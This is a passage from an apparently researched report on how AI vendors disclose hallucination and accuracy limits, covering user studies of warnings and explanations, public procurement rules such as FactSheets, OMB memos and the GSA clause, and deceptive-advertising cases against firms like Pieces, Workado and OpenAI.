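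Vague warnings also have a commercial advantage. In the experiment on flattery, the explicit warnings made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, while the plain AI label had no detectable effect. A firm that wanted to keep its customers would therefore prefer the plain label. But so would a firm that wanted a short sentence that is true of every product, so a firm's choice of a vague warning is weak evidence of its motive.

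### Uncertainty stated answer by answer

Steyvers and colleagues tested a more specific warning by having the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, the average error in people's confidence fell from 26 points to 15, and their success at telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 59% to 69%.

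The researchers chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to get good results on the same data they used to test the method. This probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, though other cut-offs also helped. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which did not become more accurate. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. In ordinary use they could look up the answer, so the benefit might be greater.

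More detail about uncertainty does not always make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or doubtful words highlighted in red. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

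The poor quality of the scores may explain part of this. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary scoring methods, which often assign too much confidence to wrong answers. A false answer with little red in it may look as if someone has checked it.

Bo and colleagues also tested highlighting. On the logic questions, it reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice from 56% to 38%. The share who followed correct advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, though that drop could be due to chance. Participants rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain version, and said it gave them less confidence. A vendor that added such a feature might prevent some errors but lower its satisfaction scores.

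### Displayed reasoning and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations and sources have different effects, based on an experiment with 308 US adults. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose answers came from ChatGPT and the search product Perplexity. Each participant saw both right and wrong answers presented in four ways: with an explanation, with links to sources, with both, and with neither.

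| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of this protection against wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

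People nevertheless liked the explanations. For wrong answers without sources, an explanation raised their rating of how well the answer was justified from 2.8 to 5.5 out of 7 and cut the share who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. A company that judged its product by satisfaction and short conversations would count both changes as improvements.

The sources in this experiment were real and relevant. Worse sources might not help, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the claims.

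Evidence on the chain of thought is less clear. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 high school graduates to judge answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. They conclude that showing the model's reasoning increases false trust, but their figures do not support this. People accepted about 61% of right answers when they saw only the answer and 76% when they also saw the full reasoning. Both groups accepted about 54% of wrong answers, calculated from the published rates.

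People did better with an explanation that argued both for and against the answer, accepting 68% of right answers and about 47% of wrong ones. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The summaries that leading firms show in place of the full reasoning made little difference.

Readers also tend to miss what an argument leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgement each, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted error, and asked whether they saw a mistake. Participants reported a mistake in 69% of the arguments that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound arguments, so some of the 39% were probably lucky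 guesses.

The omissions in the hint experiments should be even harder to notice, because an argument can be otherwise complete without mentioning the hint. Park and colleagues also found that confident wording reduced people's odds of reporting an error by about 39% without changing how much they said they trusted the system, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

Expertise gives limited protection against misleading AI output. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant benefit. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors reasoned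 significantly worse than those who could consult an error-free one. The course did not prevent this, though the trial cannot show whether it helped, because all the physicians had taken it.

### Claims to be safe, and willingness to buy

There is much less evidence on safety branding. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) summarises mixed results from research on labels and certificates. Seals of approval increased trust in online shops, but a 2024 study found no effect for AI certification labels. One proposed explanation is that labels help only products that people do not yet trust much.

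Studies of purchase intentions mostly concern whether a product uses AI at all. *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (Washington State University, 2024) reports experiments in which people were less inclined to buy products such as televisions when otherwise identical descriptions included the words "artificial intelligence". In *AI-washing* (2025), 401 people learned both what a company said about its use of AI and what it really did. They judged a company that falsely denied using AI much more harshly (by 0.97 standard deviations) than one that truthfully denied it, but there was no comparable penalty for falsely claiming to use AI. People might likewise judge a firm little worse for exaggerating its safety, even after finding out, although a false safety claim can hurt customers in a way that a false claim to use AI usually does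 not.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an AI agent, but trust did not predict how much they would pay. This is a survey result, so it cannot show that a firm would gain buyers by making people more trusting.

Researchers have better ways to measure what a feature is worth. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and privacy terms. The value of a feature in dollars is

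effect of the feature on people's choices / effect of a $1 change in price

By this measure, people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations and $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) had people bid for real subscriptions, under rules that made it best to bid what the service was worth to them. Either method could measure how much people would pay for a lower hallucination rate or an outside safety test, and so show whether a firm that admits a fault loses sales.

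### Real buyers, real marketing and repeated use

The people in these experiments were mostly online survey workers, students, physicians and consumers. A purchasing manager has more time, colleagues to consult and a contract to negotiate, but often doesn't have to check the AI's answers personally. Results from crowdworkers answering eight questions may therefore apply better to the manager's staff than to the manager.

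Surveys of business buyers could help if they disclosed who paid for them, how respondents were recruited and how many people declined. A vendor that surveys only its current customers misses those who have left. If 100 companies buy a product, 20 cancel because it gives false answers and 72 of the remaining 80 are satisfied, the vendor can truthfully report 90% satisfaction, although only 72% of the original buyers are known to be satisfied. A sponsor can also choose the questions and publish only the answers it likes. A firm that sells AI monitoring, for instance, benefits if a survey finds that executives worry about hallucination.

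Researchers with ties to industry sometimes publish findings that are unwelcome to companies that sell chatbots. Kim and colleagues' experiment and the flattery experiment are both examples. Two of the researchers on the first worked at Microsoft, and three of those on the second worked at Microsoft or Google DeepMind by the time the paper appeared.

The experiments also used little real marketing. Kıyak and colleagues tested ChatGPT's own warning, but Kim and colleagues replaced the brand with an invented name, which removed any effect of the maker's reputation. Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies promote their tools as reliable while posting disclaimers, and that this promotion can suppress the doubt the disclaimers are supposed to raise. To measure that effect, an experiment would have to vary the claims on a vendor's sales page and show it to people before they use the product.

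Most participants used the system for one short session. *Safety Nudges* (2026) is closer to normal use because its browser extension added warnings to ChatGPT and Claude while people used them over several weeks. The researchers caution that week-to-week changes may have come from different tasks or from participants' awareness of the study, and that only longer trials can show whether people keep paying attention to the warnings. Computer security research suggests they may not, since users gradually stop noticing warnings they see often.

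Errors were also far more common in many of these experiments than in most current products. Kim, Palod, Villavicencio and their colleagues all made half the answers wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Someone whose assistant has been right 50 times in a row has much less reason to check the next answer.

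## What public buyers ask and what vendors answer

A public body that buys AI software can demand written answers from the seller before it signs a contract. In 2023 a group of US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, partly to do this together. Its form for vendors, the AI FactSheet, has 23 open-ended questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organisations have used the form. The paper examines 39 completed FactSheets and draws on interviews with nine vendors and ten officials.

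The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* covers much of what a careful buyer would want to know, starting with what the product does and how the vendor trained it. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* shows some of the later questions, such as how well the product performs, how often the vendor updates the model, and whether a customer can keep the old version. But the vendor answers each question in a text box and decides how much to write. The Coalition's reviewers mainly check that the form is complete, not that the answers are accurate or technically sound.

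Vendors who want to join the GovAI Coalition or sell to its members usually have to submit a FactSheet. When they register, they promise the Coalition that they will keep it up to date. The Coalition runs a searchable registry of completed FactSheets, and one version of the form, *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warns vendors that their answers may be published. A FactSheet may therefore be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product, which gives the vendor a reason to use it to promote the product.

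### What the vendors wrote

Two of the researchers scored the 39 FactSheets with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group. The rubric gives 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for substantive information. They scored each FactSheet separately on intended use, governance, training data and testing, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

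Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets scored a 3. On training data, 22 scored a 1, ten a 2 and seven a 3. Some vendors wrote only that they had collected their data "with proprietary methods" or had used "tens of thousands of images". On testing, 22 scored a 1. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those named or alluded to a measure, such as accuracy.

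| Score | What the rubric requires on performance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reassurance without specifics, or nothing | An office chatbot with "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" |
| 2 | Some information, such as a result without the method | An office chatbot with a precision of 79.5% and a target of 90% |
| 3 | Method, results, who ran the test, and when the vendor repeats it | None of the 39 |

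The two chatbots in the table show why a vendor might prefer to be vague. The second vendor disclosed more, and admitted that its product was still well short of its own target. An official comparing the two forms quickly could easily prefer the vendor that promised "high accuracy".

Some vendors answered the performance question with a business benefit instead. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure is useful to a police department or housing office, but the buyer also needs to know how many of the faster reports contain false statements.

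Vendors scored high in the rubric's "use and context limitations" category, but they could do so by clearly explaining a product's intended use, such as helping staff review building permits, without disclosing known failures. The results therefore resemble those for system cards, in which developers report abilities more fully than limitations.

The scores are rough, because the rubric was not designed for this form and the researchers had to decide which answers counted towards which subject. The vendors had also chosen to take part in a project about openness, so vendors who did not take part might well have disclosed less. The study is better evidence about small suppliers than about the largest AI companies, since none of the vendors interviewed worked for an organisation with more than 200 people.

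### Why vendors held back

Several vendors worried about public records laws, which let people request documents that a government holds. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act. A competitor could therefore obtain a vendor's answers. Another vendor did not want to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge".

The vendor who complained about records requests also wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its FactSheet, and said that companies that share more with state and local governments get better opportunities. These positions are compatible if the vendor wants to publicize what the product is for while keeping secret how it works. But that explains missing details about prompts and training better than missing test results. A competitor learns almost nothing about a chatbot's design from learning that it answered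 450 of 500 questions correctly. The competitor could use a bad result in its own sales pitch, but a vendor that withholds the result for that reason is hiding bad news rather than protecting a trade secret.

Many vendors also build their products on another company's model and cannot find out what data that company used. Kuehnert and colleagues describe these vendors as unable to answer more than unwilling. That is a good excuse for a low score on training data but a weaker one for a low score on testing, because a vendor can test its finished product on questions about building permits no matter who made the underlying model.

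Some vendors may never have run a test, as in Dye's model. The 18 FactSheets that named or alluded to a measure but gave no number could come from these vendors or from vendors hiding a bad result. An official can help to tell the two apart by asking whether the vendor has run the test, since a vendor hiding a bad result would then have to admit that it ran the test, refuse to answer, or lie.

### The case for the form as a conversation starter

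Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet works poorly as a way to assess quality but is useful as the start of a longer exchange. One vendor, asked about poor operating conditions, wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". An official could reply by describing the city's use and asking for results on it. Another vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, and an official could ask who the reviewers are and what they look for.

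A privacy specialist in one city described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted that the question was not a trap. The city and the vendor then worked on the problem together. This supports the argument that commercial incentives shape what vendors say about limitations, because a vendor that expects a bad answer to end the sale has a strong reason to avoid giving one.

But the evidence that dialogue produces better information comes from people who had chosen to join the Coalition, and the study did not compare purchases with and without follow-up questions. A private conversation also helps only one buyer. If a vendor tells San José in a meeting that its product struggles with Vietnamese, the next city to read the FactSheet will not know. And unless an official gets the answer in writing and puts it into the contract, the vendor may not have to stand by it.

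Officials also need to know what to ask. A finance specialist from a small city told the researchers that the technical details didn't matter, only how the product solved the problem. That is a sensible priority for someone with many other purchases to make, but it leads officials to ask about the subject vendors already write about most. Both vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the staff to interpret detailed technical answers. Some agencies rely instead on security certificates, which do not show how often a chatbot gives false answers.

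Kuehnert and colleagues therefore advise the Coalition not to base its planned quality certification on FactSheets alone. They recommend adding independent audits, trials and tests, and helping governments share their experience of products they have bought.

### Making one answer usable

One vendor in the study reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". This is better than no number, and it probably deserves a 2 on the rubric. Suppose the product is a chatbot that answers residents' questions about permits, and a city expects 1,000 questions a week. Officials could ask:

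1. What counted as accurate? An answer with the right fee and the wrong deadline might pass one test and fail another.
2. What happened in the other 10% of cases? If the chatbot said it didn't know and gave a phone number, the city can expect about 100 extra calls a week. If it invented an answer, about 100 residents a week may act on something false.
3. How many questions did the test include? With 45 right out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. With 900 right out of 1,000, the range is about 88% to 92%.
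4. Where did the questions come from, and had the developers used any of them to build or adjust the product?
5. How did accuracy vary between subjects and languages?
6. Who marked the answers, and did they know the local rules?
7. Which version did the vendor test, when, and with what settings? Will the city get that version?
8. Did the vendor run the test more than once, and is 90% the best result or the average?
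9. How well do the city's own staff or its current website do on the same questions?
10. Can the city run the test itself with its own questions, and what will the vendor do if the result is much lower?

The fifth question can matter a great deal. Suppose the vendor's test had 800 easy questions, such as opening hours, and 200 hard ones about planning rules. The chatbot got 98% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones right, or 90% overall. In a city where half of all questions are hard, it would be right only 78% of the time. The vendor's 90% would still be true, but the city would get more than twice as many wrong answers as it expected.

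A good reply might be that two permit clerks checked the chatbot's responses to 1,000 questions picked at random from two cities' enquiry forms, and found that 900 were right, 60 referred the question to staff and 40 were wrong, mostly about fees. The city could then stop the chatbot from answering questions about fees, or show residents the official fee table.

The tenth question also partly solves the problem of expertise. A permit clerk who knows nothing about sparse autoencoders can still tell whether a deadline is right. At three minutes per answer, marking 200 answers takes ten hours. If the true rate of correct answers were 90%, a score as low as 164 out of 200 (82%) would be very unlikely. The city would still need someone to choose a fair sample of questions, but this takes much less technical knowledge than judging a vendor's account of its training data.

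The Australian government gives buyers similar help in *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026), which pairs questions with advice on what to look for in a good answer and what to get in writing. Written confirmation is especially useful when a salesperson has answered from memory.

### What US federal buyers must ask for

Federal agencies have more bargaining power and more detailed instructions than a city, but they share some of its problems. Congress's audit office, GAO, lists monitoring performance among the long-standing difficulties of government purchasing. It adds newer concerns about AI, including flawed training data and models that get worse over time.

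In 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, issued two memos on buying AI. The first, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, as well as later renewals of older contracts. Agencies must, as far as practicable, test products before choosing one, and contracts must let them keep testing afterwards. For independent tests, agencies must use data they have defined. The data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as close as possible to what the product will handle in real use.

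These tests give an agency much of the information missing from a vendor's own figure. A vendor cannot train its product on questions it has never seen, and cannot run the test ten times and report the best score. If an agency lets the vendor do the testing, it must, where practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. The contract must also describe the vendor's testing procedures, and the vendor cannot stop officials from sharing the test results within the agency.

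The memo is less strict about updates. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. It also suggests that agencies consider asking for notice of new features. It encourages them to prefer documentation that helps them give evidence or reasons for a system's output, but doesn't require any particular method of explanation. The memo excludes ordinary commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, so it may not cover much of the AI that officials use.

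The second memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out an order by President Trump that language models bought by the government should be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad output. They may also ask for more, including benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy, the results and methods of bias tests, and features that make a model cite its sources.

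Most large developers already publish the four required items, so a vendor can comply by sending the agency its public system card, with whatever omissions that card has. Writing in Lawfare (2026), Hickok similarly criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The objection is sound for this memo, although the April memo separately gives agencies the right to run their own tests.

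OMB goes further on consequences in the December memo. It tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Both memos bind agencies, which must then write the terms into contracts to bind vendors. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, issued its own mandatory procurement policy for this purpose in May 2026. The December memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

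### The contract clause of October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, has gone further by writing a clause for the contracts themselves. The new duties proposed in its first draft, published in March 2026, include change management and performance standards (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026). After two rounds of comments, GSA issued a final version that took effect on October 19. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule, which would require another public consultation (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026).

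Under the clause, a vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to make its language model accurate and objective, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The government can run automated tests for truthfulness, safety and bias, and can suspend use of the model at any time. If a material change makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe, less truthful or less effective, the vendor must tell the government within seven days. Will's account includes no required error rate or method of explanation.

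The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor therefore cannot escape its duties under the clause by disclaiming all responsibility for accuracy on its website. Unlike OMB's April memo, the clause expressly covers document and office software with a built-in language model.

In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private companies copy another feature, which combines notice of a model change with access to the replacement and a chance to test it. This is more useful than notice alone, because an agency that learns on Monday that its model will disappear on Friday can do little with the warning.

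Vendors influenced the final text. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of the June draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" and its possible exclusion of open-source AI. Robles (2026) writes in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final language includes changes some industry groups had requested.

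Some of those changes are reasonable. "Unbiased" is very hard to test, and a firm might fairly refuse to promise it. Another change, which Nvidia had supported, gives subcontractors duties under the clause only if they handle government data. This spares a company that only wrote some of the software, but when an agency asks how a component works, the contract may not require that company to help the vendor answer. Vendors in the FactSheet study already struggled to get that kind of information from their suppliers.

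### Britain, the European Union and IEEE

The UK government has mostly relied on guidance. PPN 017, a procurement policy note from February 2025, gives departments optional questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether the service will use AI. The questions do not cover error rates, test conditions, known failures or notice of model changes. Britain's 2020 guidelines for AI procurement encourage buyers to consider explainability and testing but leave them to write the contract terms. Central departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools, using a template with space for performance and risks. Because departments fill in these records, they have a reason to press suppliers for the figures.

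The European Commission's model contractual clauses are closer to a finished contract. The March 2025 update has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Public bodies don't have to use the clauses, but a supplier that signs a contract containing them must comply. In the full version, the parties write the expected accuracy and how to measure it into an annex. The supplier must describe what could make the system perform badly, submit to audits, and help the public body explain individual decisions, including the main factors behind them.

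That last duty is difficult for a language model supplier. Given the results of the hint experiments, a supplier could meet the clause on paper with a fluent but unfaithful explanation. Compliance would be easier to check if the clause required the supplier to change the input and show whether the decision changed.

IEEE 3119, published in 2025 by the engineering association IEEE, is a voluntary standard for how public bodies buy AI. It covers defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring the result. It can help officials decide which failures and tests to ask about, and when to ask. An answer binds the vendor only if the buyer writes it into the contract.

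| | OMB, April 2025 | OMB, December 2025 | GSA clause, October 2026 | EU full model clauses, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | From the agency's own tests | Optional benchmark scores | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy | Accuracy levels in an annex |
| Test conditions | Vendor's procedures go into the contract | Optional, for bias tests | Government chooses its own tests | Measures agreed in an annex |
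| Known failures | Agency looks for limits in trials | Whatever the vendor's card includes | Notice when performance gets worse | Supplier describes foreseeable problems |
| Explanation methods | Encouraged, none specified | Optional source citations | None in Will's account | Help with individual decisions |
| Right to test | Yes | Left to the April memo | Yes | Yes, through audits |
| Notice of model changes | Agencies should consider it | Optional updated disclosures | Within seven days, if the change is harmful | Updated documentation |
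| Binding on the vendor | Once in the contract | Once in the contract | Yes, where the clause applies | Yes, once signed |

### Which requirements change what a vendor gains

A vendor deciding whether to exaggerate its product's accuracy weighs the sales it might win against what it might lose if the buyer finds out. If exaggerating is worth $100,000 and discovery would cost $400,000, exaggerating pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 25%. A contract that raises the cost of discovery to $800,000 lowers that limit to 12.5%. But if nobody tests the product and the chance of discovery is only 2%, the vendor gains by exaggerating under either contract. Testing also fails to deter exaggeration if the vendor loses nothing when the buyer discovers the truth.

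By this reasoning, a buyer does best to test the system on its own hidden questions and sign a contract under which a bad result costs the vendor money. The two OMB memos together come close to this, since one provides for the test and the other ties some requirements to payment. But qualifications such as "where practicable" leave agencies a lot of room to do less, and a short-staffed agency will probably use it. The EU clauses can have a similar effect if the buyer writes a demanding figure into the accuracy annex and checks that the system meets it.

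GSA's right to suspend a model at any time gives the government power over a vendor, but it is a poorly targeted incentive because a vendor with an excellent product faces the same risk. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which tied suspension more closely to poor performance. The clause also caps what a vendor owes for removing its system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

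On its own, the seven-day notice could even discourage testing, because a vendor must report any increase in false answers it finds after an update but can avoid finding one by not checking. The government's right to run its own tests reduces this problem, since it may find faults that the vendor didn't look for.

Requests for acceptable use policies, system cards and completed FactSheets mostly just give officials another document. The documents save officials time, and the requests can reveal a vendor that has nothing to send, but a vendor with a poor product can produce them almost as easily as one with a good product. Exaggerating a FactSheet answer becomes much riskier for the vendor if the city attaches the answer to the contract, tests it and can withhold payment if it is false. Vendors might respond by writing even less, so the city would also have to treat a missing number as a reason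 not to buy.

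## What courts and regulators have found or alleged

Most customers have no contract that lets them withhold payment if an accuracy figure turns out to be false, so they depend on regulators and courts to punish false advertising. Regulators can also demand a firm's internal records, which researchers almost never see, so legal cases could be the best evidence of what firms knew about their products' faults.

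Very few cases about AI firms' claims have produced a finding, which comes from a judge, jury or tribunal that has weighed the evidence. A complaint contains only one side's allegations. A settlement ends the dispute, usually without an admission, and a firm may settle because a trial would cost more.

### What the law counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the US states apply similar tests for deception. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the state's test, under which a statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer and leave that customer worse off. The FTC also asks whether the claim is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. For example, a false hallucination rate for hospital software is clearly material, but a false story about how the firm chose its name probably isn't.

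Neither test requires an intent to deceive, so a court could rule that a firm misled its customers without deciding whether it lied to increase sales. In Florida, though, what the firm knew affects the penalty, which can reach $10,000 per violation if it knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Vague praise, which courts call puffery, is usually legal because they assume that nobody relies on it.

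A firm also needs evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. A vendor that advertises 98% accuracy without testing has broken this rule, even if a later test confirms the figure.

### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions and drafted clinical notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which equals 0.001%.

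To be 95% confident that the true rate of severe hallucinations is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time clinician. The reported rate also depends on what counts as "severe", so a firm could report a tiny rate for a product that often makes smaller errors.

The Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate", and that at least four major Texas hospitals had been supplying patients' data to the product. In the same announcement, the Attorney General stated outright that Pieces "made deceptive claims". According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, however, the state's legal allegation was only that the claims "may have violated" its consumer-protection law. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained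 that it had represented its hallucination rate accurately.

WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that the two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces paid nothing but agreed that, if it advertised such figures again, it would explain clearly what they meant and how it had calculated them. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes that states can police AI marketing under existing laws. The settlement is less useful for studying the firm's motives. Texas announced no hallucination rate of its own, so outsiders cannot tell whether Pieces's figures were slightly wrong or wrong by a factor of 1,000, or whether the company knew.

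### Workado and the 98% claim

The evidence against Workado is more specific. The company sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed the tool was over 98% accurate "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, where tossing a coin would be right about 50% of the time.

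The FTC alleged that Workado had claimed to use blog posts and Wikipedia entries in developing the tool, although the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The 98% figure might have been right for academic papers, in which case Workado applied it too broadly. The alleged claim about blog posts is harder to excuse, because a company that describes its training material can be expected to have checked it.

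The FTC proposed an order against Workado in April 2025 and approved the final version on August 28, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products without "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of the order. Like the Texas settlement, the order is not a court's finding that the allegations were true.

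The standard for competent evidence about an AI product is still unsettled. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects such evidence to include information about how the vendor trained and tested the model. If so, a vendor could not defend a figure by citing a good score on a test that resembled the model's training data but not its customers' work.

### Other cases, and enforcement now

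| Firm | Claim or omission | What the authority alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (US) | "The world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's | FTC order, 2025; paid $193,000 |
| IntelliVision (US) | Facial recognition free of gender and racial bias | It lacked the evidence to support this | FTC order, 2025; no payment |
| DeepSeek (Italy) | Warnings about hallucination | They were not clear or immediate enough | Binding commitments to improve them, around the start of 2026 |

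All three cases ended without a court ruling on the claims. The Italian case is the closest European parallel because it directly concerned hallucination. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, got DeepSeek to warn users more clearly. General warnings had little effect in experiments, so the change may have improved DeepSeek's legal position more than its users' judgement.

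The FTC has become more selective under President Trump but still pursues false performance claims. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose software could write customer reviews, partly because the agency said the order burdened AI innovation. But it had completed the Workado case four months earlier, and had also sued Air AI over claims about its sales chatbots and how much money buyers would make. The agency seems to distinguish between restricting what an AI tool can do and punishing false claims about it. The states have meanwhile filed much larger suits against OpenAI.

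OpenAI has won one of the few court rulings on an AI hallucination. Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued for defamation after a journalist received ChatGPT output stating that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and partly because the journalist had not believed the story. The case was about harm to a person's reputation, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a warning inside a product can correct a misleading advertisement for it.

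### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state objects to advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and to social media posts that promote it for managing health care. It alleges that these "do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong". It also disputes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

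OpenAI could call Altman's phrase puffery and note that ChatGPT displays an on-screen warning that it can make mistakes. Florida can reply that people see the advertisement before the warning, and that such general warnings seem to have little effect.

Florida's evidence of unreliability is mixed, and the state chose the number that best suited its case. It cites a study by public broadcasters in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers. That figure covers several companies' assistants and includes poor sourcing. The broadcasters found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, and Google's Gemini did far worse than the others.

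It also cites a study in which people who used AI to work out what was wrong with them did no better than people without it. The models did well when researchers gave them the full case directly, but problems arose when ordinary people described their symptoms and interpreted the replies, as people do in OpenAI's advertising.

Florida bases a separate count of fraudulent misrepresentation on the claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." OpenAI can argue that "helps" is a weak claim, and that "by default" describes protections that are switched on automatically. Florida alleges that the free version has no age check, and that parents receive alerts only if they link their account to the child's, and then only in limited situations. Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated users' ages from their behaviour, but this doesn't verify age, and a 14-year-old whom the software takes for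 an adult won't get the protections for teenagers.

Florida further alleges that OpenAI presented safety as "core to our mission" while cutting safety work short. According to the complaint, the company moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and reduced months of testing to one week. If internal records confirm this, they would be strong evidence of a commercial motive. For now, the account relies largely on former employees and press reports. Florida claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes these allegations but has not yet proved them.

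Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. Some of the states want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

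OpenAI's reply to the eight states would answer much of Florida's case too. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company described its protections for young users as "industry-leading" and conceded that "no system can be perfect". It also mentioned parental controls, reminders to take breaks and versions of its models suited to users' ages. These measures are relevant to whether OpenAI takes reasonable care, but they are a weaker answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what customers understood when they read the claims.

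### California's suit and the Hugging Face incident

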